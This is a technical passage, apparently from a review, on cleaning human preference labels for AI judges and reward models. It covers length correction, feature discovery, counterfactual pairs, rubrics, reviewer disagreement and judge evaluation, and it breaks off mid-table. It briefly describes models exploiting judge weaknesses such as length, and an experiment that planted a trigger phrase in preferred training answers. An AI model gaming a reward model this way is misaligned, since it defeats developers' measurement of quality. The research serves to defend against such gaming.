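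The consistency filter from Sojib and Begum relies on correct demonstrations resembling one another and mistakes varying. It was worse at catching some of the expert's deliberate errors, missing 13 of 30 in a can-moving task because the expert moved efficiently towards the wrong goal. A careful reviewer who applies the wrong criterion would be similarly hard to detect. If most reviewers trusted answer B's table, the filter would treat 44 as the normal count and flag 45 as an anomaly.

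None of the experiments above compares masking the false sentences in training critiques with deleting them. A simple test would be to train three copies of a judge on the same human critiques, with the false sentences left in for the first copy, masked for the second and deleted for the third. The test would then compare how often each copy reaches the right verdict and how many false claims it makes.

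## Keeping irrelevant features of the answers out of the judge's criteria

A reviewer can read both answers carefully, give the same verdict twice and still choose answer B for its neat table. If the judge should measure correctness, training it on that verdict teaches it the wrong criterion. Length can have the same effect, and so can an assertive tone, as Hosking and colleagues found. Filters for careless reviewers or false sentences won't remove these verdicts, because they involve no such error.

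Developers can estimate how much an irrelevant feature affects verdicts and subtract that effect, change the training data until the feature no longer predicts the winner, or score each criterion separately and choose which ones count.

### Subtracting the effect of length

Subtraction starts by adding a term for length to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r_B − r_A + β × (length of B − length of A))

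Here β measures how much extra length helps an answer when quality stays the same. The developer estimates β from many comparisons, then sets the length term to zero when judging.

Suppose reviewers choose B over A 62% of the time, B is 200 words longer, and β is 0.5 per 100 words.

1. A win rate of 62% corresponds to a total of ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49 inside the brackets.
2. Length contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.00.
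3. The difference in quality, r_B − r_A, is therefore 0.49 − 1.00 = −0.51.
4. σ(−0.51) is about 0.38.

At equal length, B would win only about 38% of the time, so the correction reverses the verdict.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. The formula has one term for the two models, one for the difference in length and one for the difficulty of the instruction. The length term levels off, because another 100 words matter less when an answer is already much longer than the other. The formula was used to correct an AI judge's verdicts, but the arithmetic is the same for human ones.

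A model could easily raise its score on the uncorrected benchmark by writing longer answers. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when the researchers told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although a rise of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.07). In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate still ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the length the researchers asked for.

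A reward model needs more than an extra term for length, because it reads the whole answer and can pick up length by itself. If training adds 0.5 points per 100 words to the scores r and lowers β by the same amount, every prediction stays the same. The whole effect of length could therefore end up in r, and setting the extra term to zero wouldn't remove it. Dubois's team largely avoids this because its formula doesn't use the text of the answers. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this problem called ODIN, which learns one score for quality and another for length, and trains the quality score to be unrelated to length.

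Developers can also edit a finished reward model by changing w, the list of weights in its final layer. Suppose that, in the model's internal representation, the direction d (a vector of length 1) separates good answers from answers that merely exploit the judge's weaknesses. Replacing w with

w − (w · d)d

stops anything along d from affecting the score. *HARVE* (2026) removes several such directions at once, which it finds from a small set of matched pairs. This made eight reward models harder to exploit without reducing their general accuracy. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), the score is a weighted sum of features that people can read, so a developer can turn down a single one.

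### When length carries real information

The regression measures how often longer answers win, but not why. If some win because they include a step the user needs, β includes the value of that step, and the correction penalises it. Suppose that of the 0.5 points per 100 words in the example, only 0.2 reflects a liking for length and 0.3 reflects useful content. The correction should then subtract 0.40, not 1.00, which makes B's corrected rate 52% instead of 38%. B wins under the smaller correction and loses under the larger one, and the comparisons alone can't show which correction is right. Liu and colleagues prove that the comparisons can't settle this in the extreme case, where quality and the irrelevant feature always rise and fall together.

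Dubois and colleagues found a way to exploit this over-correction. They cut a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting answers won 3.7% of comparisons, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and estimated a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. A penalty on large length effects reduced this estimate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

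*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes that length alone should never lead a judge to prefer a wrong answer, which is a more sensible target than making scores independent of length. It tests this on school mathematics questions, where an answer can be longer or shorter and still be correct. An older reward model favoured long answers on this test, while some recent ones over-corrected and penalised them.

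By this standard, the correlation between scores and length isn't very informative. The best method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) lowered it to 0.468. That could be too high or too low, depending on how much better the longer answers really were.

### Finding the features behind recorded choices

To subtract a feature, a developer has to know about it. Some are easy to guess and count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold text. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, search for features without a list:

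1. A language model turns each answer into a vector, and the method subtracts one answer's vector from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes data with a few active features at a time, learns 32 features of these differences. About four are active in a typical pair.
2. Another language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. A third then looks for the described feature in 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the two match better than chance.
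3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

The team applied this to seven datasets. The table shows some of the features it found, with the change in win rate in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
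| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Anthropic-HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit (SHP) | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

When predicting reviewers' choices, the features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a full reward model did. Where reviewers had written down their reasons, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for features chosen at random. An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), also turns preference data into readable principles, but Movva's team found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

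The sustainability result shows why someone should read the pairs before acting on such a list. In the examples the researchers looked at, sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked, so the reviewers were right to mark those answers down. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of these reviewers placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a judge trained on their choices could learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who asked about it.

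Movva's team left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, because the vectors probably don't capture correctness. In the dates example, the method might detect a preference for tables, but it couldn't detect whether the table had the right count.

Once a developer has identified the feature, relabelling is straightforward. On Chatbot Arena, many voters preferred answers that complied with harmful requests to answers that refused them. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest and trained a small reward model on the relabelled data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, with no measurable loss on other subjects. Reversing labels had mostly failed in Yeh and Li's tests, but their detectors flagged pairs for many different reasons, whereas these pairs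 shared a single pattern that someone had checked.

However, the researchers overruled a sincere preference because they considered it unsafe. The voters hadn't made a mistake, and refusing a request is a relevant feature of an answer. The benchmark uses the same standard, so its results show that the relabelling worked but not that the standard is right.

### Adding pairs that separate quality from style

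Instead of changing old labels, a developer can add pairs in which the irrelevant feature is no help. For a judge of correctness in the dates example, three pairs would do:

- A bare "45" beats "44" in a neat table.
- "45" in a neat table beats a bare "44".
- A bare "45" ties with "45" in a neat table.

A judge can fit all three only by scoring the count and ignoring the table.

Such pairs are harder to produce for longer answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) starts with pairs in which neither answer has the unwanted feature, then has a language model add jargon, lists, vagueness or extra length to the rejected one. The judge learns not to prefer a worse answer because it contains jargon. But if jargon appears only in rejected answers, the judge may learn to penalize jargon itself, a new bias in the opposite direction. The method can mix in ordinary examples to limit such side effects.

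Liu and colleagues borrow answers from other prompts instead of rewriting answers. For the question about dates, they label "45" as better than a long, well-formatted recipe, because only "45" addresses the question. They label a recipe and a letter about tax as a tie for the same question, because neither addresses it. With these pairs added, style no longer predicts which answer is preferred. The longer answer was chosen in about 60% of the original 700,000 pairs, while lengths were more balanced in the enlarged set of 2.4 million.

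The new judge's average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.2%, compared with 80.6% for the ordinary judge. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on hard chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. When each judge picked the best of 64 answers, the new judge's picks averaged 1,770 characters, compared with 2,992 for the ordinary judge's. The researchers also put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. The ordinary judge learned to favour answers with this phrase, and the new judge favoured them less. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), from a different group, also found the approach effective.

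An answer borrowed from another question is usually easy to reject, so it teaches the judge to check for relevance but not to tell a correct answer from a slightly wrong one. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds pairs that differ in quality. In its method, Crome, a language model lists what makes an answer to the question good, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of these respects while changing as little else as possible. Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. A tie works like a soft label of 50%, so the loss is lowest when the judge gives both answers the same score.

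The table shows the percentage of RewardBench pairs that three versions of a 9-billion-parameter judge ranked correctly. All three learned from UltraFeedback.

| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| Answers from other prompts (RRM) | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

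Crome was also more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of altered text, such as paraphrases or answers with irrelevant code added. Crome led RRM by 5.3 points on RewardBench when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the new pairs, and by 2.6 when the weaker Gemma 3 27B wrote them. The smaller lead with Gemma suggests that the writing model's knowledge matters as well as the method, though Srivastava and colleagues take the Gemma result as a sign that the method matters more.

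They also tried paraphrasing an answer and labelling the two versions as a tie, but this helped less on RewardBench than ties under unrelated questions. The researchers point out that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, which makes the tie label wrong. For example, a paraphrase of an answer about dates might drop the counting rule.

### Scoring criteria separately

A developer can also replace the single verdict with a rubric, a list of separate questions about each answer. The judge scores every item, and the overall score is a weighted sum. For the dates example:

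score = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × working shown + w₃ × layout

If answer A scores 1 for correctness and 0 on the other two criteria, and answer B scores the reverse, A wins only if the weight on correctness, w₁, is greater than the sum of the other two weights, w₂ + w₃. A developer can set w₃ to zero by hand or fit all the weights to human judgments.

*Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) introduced AutoCalibrate, an early method for selecting criteria. It generates and refines scoring criteria for a language model to find those whose scores correlate best with experts' scores. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) instead fit the weighting of the criteria. A language model answers nine questions about a conversation, covering qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the quality of citations, and gives a probability for each possible answer. A small neural network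 combines these probabilities to predict each reviewer's satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of the network is shared across reviewers and part is specific to each one, so it can allow for a reviewer who cares unusually strongly about conciseness. Its typical error was under half a point, about half that of the language model alone.

Both methods select or weight criteria by how well they predict human judgments, so the criteria reflect whatever the reviewers liked. If neat tables swayed most reviewers, layout will get a large weight. The criteria need to be fitted to judgments from people who had time to check the facts, and even then, a criterion can predict those judgments well without being a legitimate basis for judging answers.

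A rubric can also reintroduce a preference for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 study in which 90.2% of the rubric weight went to items that reward the presence of something, such as an explanation or an example. Longer answers tended to satisfy more of these items, but length had no such link to items that reward an absence, such as containing no false statements. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues more broadly that judges rely on several correlated features at once, so correcting for one can push the model in training to exploit another. A developer who removes the effect of length should therefore check whether bold text or flattery has taken its place.

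More recent work concerns the stability of rubrics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites 2026 studies on locked rubrics that tie each score to evidence, and on how changing a rubric affects agreement between people and AI judges.

### Criteria that change during grading

Locking a rubric too early causes a different problem, because people often don't know their criteria until they have seen some answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and writes several possible checks for each. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the check for each criterion that best fits those grades.

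The researchers first compared EvalGen with SPADE, which chooses criteria without human help. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Each set also rejected 39% of the good outputs, so neither would be safe to use alone. On summaries of medical calls, each set caught only a third of the bad outputs, though EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five.

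Nine practitioners used EvalGen on a task that extracted the names of well-known people and organisations from tweets. As they graded, they added criteria and changed what existing ones meant, which the researchers call *criteria drift*. Some went back to revise earlier grades. One found rules while grading that weren't in the original instructions, and another said that everyone should have to look at 20 examples first. The study was small, and its participants volunteered because the problem interested them, but the task doesn't seem unusual enough to explain the result.

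A reviewer's criteria can drift during grading, so the first 20 verdicts may follow different criteria from the last 20. A consistency test would count the changes against the reviewer, although the later verdicts may be better. If the developer fits rubric weights to all the verdicts, the weights will be a compromise between the reviewer's old and current criteria. It would be better to let reviewers grade a trial batch, settle the rubric, and then have them regrade the batch.

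Drift doesn't always lead to better criteria, however. Someone who has just read ten answers with neat tables may start to expect a table.

### Who decides that a feature is irrelevant

A regression can show that layout changes verdicts, but someone has to decide whether it should. In these studies, the reviewers rarely made that decision. Dubois's team chose to remove the effect of length, Movva's team chose to overrule the votes against refusals, and Crome uses a language model to list the good qualities.

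There is a strong case that clear layout is part of quality. A correct answer with a table showing 28 days in March and 17 in April would be better than a bare "45", because the user could check the sum. Most reviewers seem to agree. In the Community Alignment data, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points. But reviewers differed most on this feature, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

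A reasonable compromise is to score correctness and clarity separately and let clarity decide only between answers that are equally correct. Layout can then never make a wrong answer win. *One Bias After Another* applies the same standard to length. This works for counting days, but less well for a wedding speech, where there is little to be correct about and style is most of what the user asked for.

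Whether a feature is irrelevant also depends on who will read the answers. The complaint that B's table was hard to read on a phone is irrelevant to whether 44 is the right count, but it is a fair criticism of the layout if most of the system's users read its answers on their phones.

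## Telling a reviewer's error from legitimate disagreement

Suppose two answers to the dates question both give the correct count, but one is just "45" and the other also shows the sum. Six of ten reviewers prefer the short answer because they only wanted the number, while four prefer the worked answer because they can check it. Nobody has made a mistake, but a filter that flags verdicts for contradicting the majority would wrongly mark the other four verdicts as errors.

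The main objection to filtering is that it can discard legitimate disagreement. When people differ for good reasons, removing the minority's judgments trains the AI judge to answer contested questions confidently, and always with the same group's view.

### What a 6–4 split teaches a judge

A developer can turn the ten verdicts into training data in three ways:

| Training data | Reward gap with the lowest loss | What the judge predicts |
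|---|---|---|
| Majority label: the short answer wins | No finite value | Nearly everyone prefers the short answer |
| Pair removed | Depends on other pairs | Depends on other pairs |
| Soft label of 0.6 | ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 | 60% prefer the short answer |

Training on a majority label pushes the judge towards certainty, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between its scores for the two responses grows. If reviewers split the same way on similar pairs, the majority labels all agree, so the data contains no opposing labels to limit the judge's confidence.

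When ten reviewers split six to four over a pair of answers, removing the pair from the training data doesn't make the judge neutral about it. If reviewers unanimously preferred short answers to questions about capital cities, for instance, the judge may also prefer short answers to sums, even though reviewers disagreed about those. A soft label that gives 60% to one answer and 40% to the other records the split. Training on the ten verdicts as separate records has the same effect.

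A soft label has limits too. With a gap of 0.41, the short answer still scores higher, so a system that always picks the highest-scoring answer will give it to every user. The label also doesn't show who the four dissenting reviewers were. They could be beginners who need to see the working, or people who weren't paying attention. With only ten reviewers, the true share who prefer the short answer could easily be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

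### Why reviewers disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of this problem. It examines pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 where reviewers preferred different answers and at least one reviewer had a strong preference. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of them and assigned each disagreement one or more causes. The table shows how often they assigned some of these causes.

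| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for instance in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced over 75% of the disagreements, which they attribute mostly to individual preferences rather than reviewers' errors.

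However, the researchers inferred these causes from the answers without asking the reviewers. Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader can attribute a disagreement to those differences even when one of the reviewers was careless. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

If they are broadly right, the reliability scores that Huang and colleagues later calculated from the same two datasets are less trustworthy. A careful reviewer with an unusual preference for brevity would get a low score for disagreeing with everyone else.

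Ordinary reward models handle pairs badly when reviewers strongly prefer opposite answers. One model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores separated the two answers by an average of 1.57 points when reviewers agreed on the winner, and still by 1.34 points when they strongly preferred opposite answers. The difference was 0.86 points when most reviewers saw a tie.

Training on every reviewer's label separately made the models less confident, but it didn't help them identify divisive pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair that reviewers agreed on. On MultiPref, the model trained on all labels scored 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. When a model gives each answer a single score, a small gap between two scores can mean either that everyone finds the answers equally good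 or that people strongly disagree.

The researchers therefore had the judge predict a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer's reward. The difference between two answers then follows a normal distribution:

r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

Here ρ allows for reviewers who judge similar answers alike. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, and one of at least 1.5 in either direction counts as a strong preference. Suppose the difference averages zero across reviewers. If its standard deviation is 0.3, about 90% of reviewers should see a tie. If its standard deviation is 2, about 20% should see a tie and 45% should strongly prefer one answer.

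This raised the AUROC on MultiPref to 0.62 without reducing accuracy at predicting reviewers' choices. A related method reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Both are weak detectors, so a developer couldn't rely on them to decide which disagreements between reviewers to preserve.

Generative judges were just as decisive when reviewers disagreed. A 2024 judge named a winner in 76% of the MultiPref pairs on which reviewers strongly disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. When reviewers disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A model that consistently refused such requests would therefore lose, even though many reviewers supported refusing. The researchers recommend removing divisive items from benchmarks, a form of filtering that discards both sides' verdicts and not just the minority's.

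### The objection from minority views

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case against treating disagreement as noise, based on a review of 346 papers on data labelling published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. It argues that majority votes silence minorities, particularly on toxicity and safety, and that statistical models which treat people as "noisy sensors" count differing views as errors. Agreement measures such as kappa can make this worse, because a developer can raise the score by dropping the people who disagree.

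The review cites evidence that people are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. It also cites a finding that 42% of experiments excluded minorities during data preparation by dropping categories with few people. Agreement can be misleading, because workers who fear losing pay may guess what the client wants instead of giving their own view.

These are good reasons to check whom a filter removes. But the review groups other people's findings by theme, and it doesn't measure how often the discarded labels were right or how a judge performs without them. Some of its evidence also supports being selective, such as its report that people with direct experience of a subject labelled it more accurately than paid crowdworkers, which implies that some labels are better than others. This supports choosing reviewers who know the subject and asking for their reasons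 more than it supports keeping every label, and Munir and colleagues also recommend both steps.

### Asking reviewers to check their own reasons

A direct way to find errors is to ask reviewers whether they still stand by their judgments. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues did this in *VariErr NLI* (2024) for a task in which people read a passage and decide whether a second statement follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither.

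Four people labelled 500 items and gave a one-sentence reason for each label. They could give an item more than one label. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons, including their own, without names, and said whether each one made sense for its label. If none of the people who had given a label still accepted their own reason for it, the label counted as an error. Otherwise it counted as legitimate variation.

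In one item, a passage says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the statement to compare with it says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two people answered "neither" because the passage gives no maximum, and they did not change their answer. A third answered "contradicts" because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, but later rejected this reason. Two of the other three people accepted the reason, so a majority vote on the reasons would have kept a label that the person who gave it had withdrawn.

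The items had 878 labels before this check and 749 after it, counting each label once per item, so about 15% were errors. The average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, which means the check removed roughly a third of the variation beyond one label per item. These figures aren't estimates for ordinary data, because the researchers chose items on which earlier reviewers had disagreed.

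The results are discouraging for automatic filters. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had several methods rank the labels from most to least suspect, then counted the actual errors among the top 100. A random ranking would put about 15 errors there.

| Method | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Average confidence in the label during training | 24 |
| Number of votes from 100 crowdworkers | 35 |
| Number of votes from the four reviewers | 42 |
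| GPT-4, reading the reasons | 46 |
| The other reviewers' opinions of the reasons | 47 |

A developer who deleted the top 100 labels by training confidence would remove about three legitimate labels for every error. GPT-4 is now old, and a current model might do better, but GPT-4 had the advantage of seeing the reasons.

The check can fail because people may drop a sound minority view after reading what everyone else wrote, or keep defending a mistake. It also can't reveal an error that its author still believes. It is slow too, as the two rounds took each person about 41 hours, or around 20 minutes of work per item for the four people combined.

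### Splitting disagreement into components

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use statistics to separate the sources of disagreement. They treat the label that reviewer i gives item j on occasion t as depending on several quantities:

label = f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| μ_j | The shared interpretation of the item | A correct count is better than a wrong one |
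| δ_ij | This reviewer's own stable interpretation | "Better" means easy to check |
| β_j | Difficulty or ambiguity that affects everyone | The instructions don't say how to count days |
| ρ_i | The reviewer's stable tendencies across items | This person often miscounts |
| σ_ijt | Passing circumstances | This person was tired that day |

If δ is zero, there is one right answer, and the remaining terms describe why reviewers miss it. If δ is large, reviewers are aiming at different answers, and a majority label misrepresents some reviewers' views. Estimating these terms separately requires several reviewers per item and, ideally, repeated judgments from each.

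The researchers used VariErr's second round to test for a shared answer. Their model predicts whether a person will accept a reason based on who wrote it, who is checking it, the item, and the pairing of writer and checker. If disagreement comes mostly from difficult items, the item should explain most of the variation. If it comes from different interpretations, certain pairs of people should consistently accept or reject each other's reasons.

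The variance was 1.16 for the checker, 0.94 for the item, 0.23 for the pairing of writer and checker, and 0.02 for the writer. Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits individual interpretations better than a single shared truth. But the item explained about four times as much variance as the pairing, and the large variance between checkers could just mean that some people are stricter. The 16 pairings of four people include each person checking their own reasons. If people tend to approve their own work, their approval would look like shared interpretation. The researchers describe the pattern as evidence for legitimate variation, not proof, since two people may also agree because they use the same faulty shortcut.

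Another of their results is more persuasive. On ambiguous items, the odds that people departed from the majority label were nine times as high as on other items, but the odds that they later rejected their own label were about a third lower. This suggests that much of the disagreement on ambiguous items was sincere, although the researchers identified ambiguity partly from the labelling patterns.

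### Inferring each reviewer's rule

Collecting reasons is expensive, and people can't always explain their own decisions. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, instead infer each reviewer's rule from the labels. Their method has two steps:

1. A language model or text-matching system marks which concepts appear in each text, such as a weapon or a request for advice.
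2. A simple model learns which concepts, or combinations of them, lead a given reviewer to label a text unsafe. It assumes that a text is safe unless one of these is present.

As a test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The inferred rules correctly reflected this difference. Across five language models acting as reviewers, the rules predicted 71% to 83% of labels.

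The team then studied DICES, in which 123 people each judged the safety of a chatbot's responses in 350 conversations. They compared these raters' inferred rules with those of safety experts and found different kinds of disagreement. Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot. Clearer instructions could fix this misunderstanding. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The safety policy was unclear on whether that was acceptable, so the developer needs to clarify it.

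Judgments also differed between groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to find this unsafe, while older people were more likely to accept it. Anyone writing a clearer policy for this case would have to choose between the two views.

The method shows what people disagree about but not why, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. If a reviewer's inferred rule is to flag harmful users, the reviewer may have misread the task or may think the whole conversation matters. The researchers reasonably called this a misunderstanding because it contradicts the instructions, but the inferred rule alone doesn't establish that the reviewer misread the task.

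They also suggest adding rules from underrepresented groups to the majority's rules. Because the rules can only mark more texts as unsafe, this would always favour the stricter side and overrule minorities who find a response acceptable.

### Keeping reviewers separate

A developer who accepts that reviewers legitimately differ still has to decide whose views the judge should follow. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes this choice explicit. Its system learns to predict each reviewer's rating of a new comment from the comment's text, the reviewer's past ratings and information such as age or gender. The developer then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws many juries that match this description, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and reports the median of these averages.

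The researchers tested this on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. Eighteen online moderators chose juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members as the juries implied by the dataset, which changed 14% of the classifications. On a scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

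A tutoring company could choose a jury of beginners to judge the two correct answers about dates. If most beginners want to see the working, the longer answer would win, even though it lost 6–4 among all reviewers. Reweighting reviewers for reliability can't do this, because it assumes everyone is trying to give the same answer.

However, the 14% figure shows only that the choice of jury matters. It doesn't show that the new classifications are better. Most people in the dataset rated only about 20 comments, so predictions about them may rely heavily on others in the same group. The system also learns careless reviewers' habits along with everyone else's preferences. Taking the median reduces the influence of a few badly predicted jurors, but Gordon and colleagues note that it helps less when the errors affect most of the jury.

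### The case for filtering

Keeping every label means keeping the careless ones too. If ten people guessed at random between two options, they would split 6–4 in one direction or the other 41% of the time, so a split alone doesn't show that their values differ. In VariErr, even paid, trained reviewers withdrew some of their labels.

Many tasks also have a correct answer. Suppose ten reviewers must choose between "45" and "44", and four of them miscount. A soft label of 0.6 would accurately record their verdicts, but it would teach the judge that the right answer is only slightly better than the wrong one. The four who miscounted would presumably not want the label to reflect their mistake.

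These arguments justify removing errors, but not removing people for being in the minority. Since the filters that Fleisig and colleagues tested often removed dissenters instead of spammers, a developer should start by removing judgments that are plainly careless.

### How to tell which case applies

No single test separates error from legitimate disagreement, but several together usually can:

| Test | Result that suggests error | Result that suggests legitimate disagreement |
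|---|---|---|
| Look up or calculate the answer | One side contradicts the facts | The facts don't settle the choice |
| Show reviewers the facts, instructions and others' reasons | They withdraw their verdict | They keep it and can defend it |
| Repeat the comparison weeks later | Verdicts change unpredictably | Verdicts stay the same |
| Examine a reviewer's verdicts on similar items | No pattern, or a rule that misreads the task | A sensible rule that predicts new verdicts |
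| Clarify the instructions and ask new reviewers | The split mostly disappears | The split remains |

The repeat test can distinguish cases that look identical in a soft label. If six reviewers firmly prefer the short answer and four the worked one, nearly all ten should repeat their verdicts. If each reviewer has no settled preference and picks the short answer with a 60% chance, only about half should repeat their verdicts, and nine or more would do so just 1.5% of the time. But someone who always misreads the instructions will also be consistent, so the developer still needs to check the facts and ask for reasons.

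If reviewers stop disagreeing once the developer clarifies the question, their old labels were answers to a different question, and the developer should collect new ones instead of blaming the reviewers.

Running all these tests on every pair that reviewers disagree about would cost too much, but a developer can test a random sample from each type of task. If reviewers withdraw most of their minority verdicts on arithmetic and almost none on layout, the developer can filter the arithmetic labels and keep the conflicting labels on layout.

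## Errors that all reviewers share, and testing a judge against imperfect labels

Developers usually test an AI judge by how often it agrees with human labels, but those labels contain mistakes too. Suppose reviewers choose between two answers, and 80% of their labels are correct. An *independent* judge is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the reviewers'. It agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

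0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77

A *copying* judge is right on only 85% of items, and all its errors are on items that the reviewers also got wrong. Because there are only two possible verdicts, its wrong verdicts always match the reviewers' wrong labels. It therefore agrees with the 80% of labels that are right and another 15% that are wrong, for a score of 95%. It scores 18 points higher than the better judge because it has learned three quarters of the reviewers' mistakes.

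The general formula is

agreement = 1 − judge's error rate − label error rate + 2 × share of items where both are wrong

A perfect judge would score 80% on these labels, so any higher score means the judge is repeating some of the mistakes. If a judge scores 95%, its true accuracy is between 75% and 85%. If it scores 77%, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 97%.

If the developer knows the label error rate and the judge's mistakes are independent of the reviewers', the developer can calculate the judge's true accuracy as (0.77 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.95. For the copying judge, the same calculation gives an impossible accuracy of 1.25, a sign that its mistakes are not independent.

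Labels this unreliable are not unusual, and individual TRIVIA+ annotators did slightly worse in training. Yet the main measure for reward models is ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a model ranks in the same order as the labels. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), developers use it largely because it needs only human preference labels, not the true quality of each answer. The paper also argues that some reward errors do more harm than others when a model trains on the rewards, a difference that ranking accuracy doesn't measure.

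### Running the training filter on the test set

Suppose a developer cleans the test labels with the same filter used on the training labels, which deletes every label that a checker model disagrees with. If the checker and the reviewers are each right about 80% of pairs and their mistakes are unrelated, the filter keeps 680 of 1,000 test labels. About 94% of those are correct, but all 680 match the checker's verdict, including the 6% that are wrong.

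| Judge | True accuracy | Agreement with all 1,000 labels | Agreement with the 680 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The independent judge | 95% | 77% | 90% |
| An exact copy of the checker | 80% | 68% | 100% |

A judge trained on data that the checker has filtered will tend to resemble the checker, so a test set filtered by the same checker overstates the judge's accuracy. PrefCleanBench uses models for scoring, which carries a related risk.

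Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, report figures for a filtered test set they built to test AI evaluators of agents, such as customer-service systems that can rebook a flight. They instructed an agent to do the same task well, adequately or badly in one respect, such as friendliness, then paired two of the resulting records. They labelled the record from the instruction to perform better as the winner. Agents don't always follow such instructions closely enough for the difference to show, so two small language models checked every pair, and either could reject it.

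Two panels of three people judged 150 of the unfiltered pairs. The majority agreed with 73.3% of the labels before filtering and 84.6% afterwards. Those percentages imply the following counts.

| Stage | Pairs left | Majority agreed with the label | Majority disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
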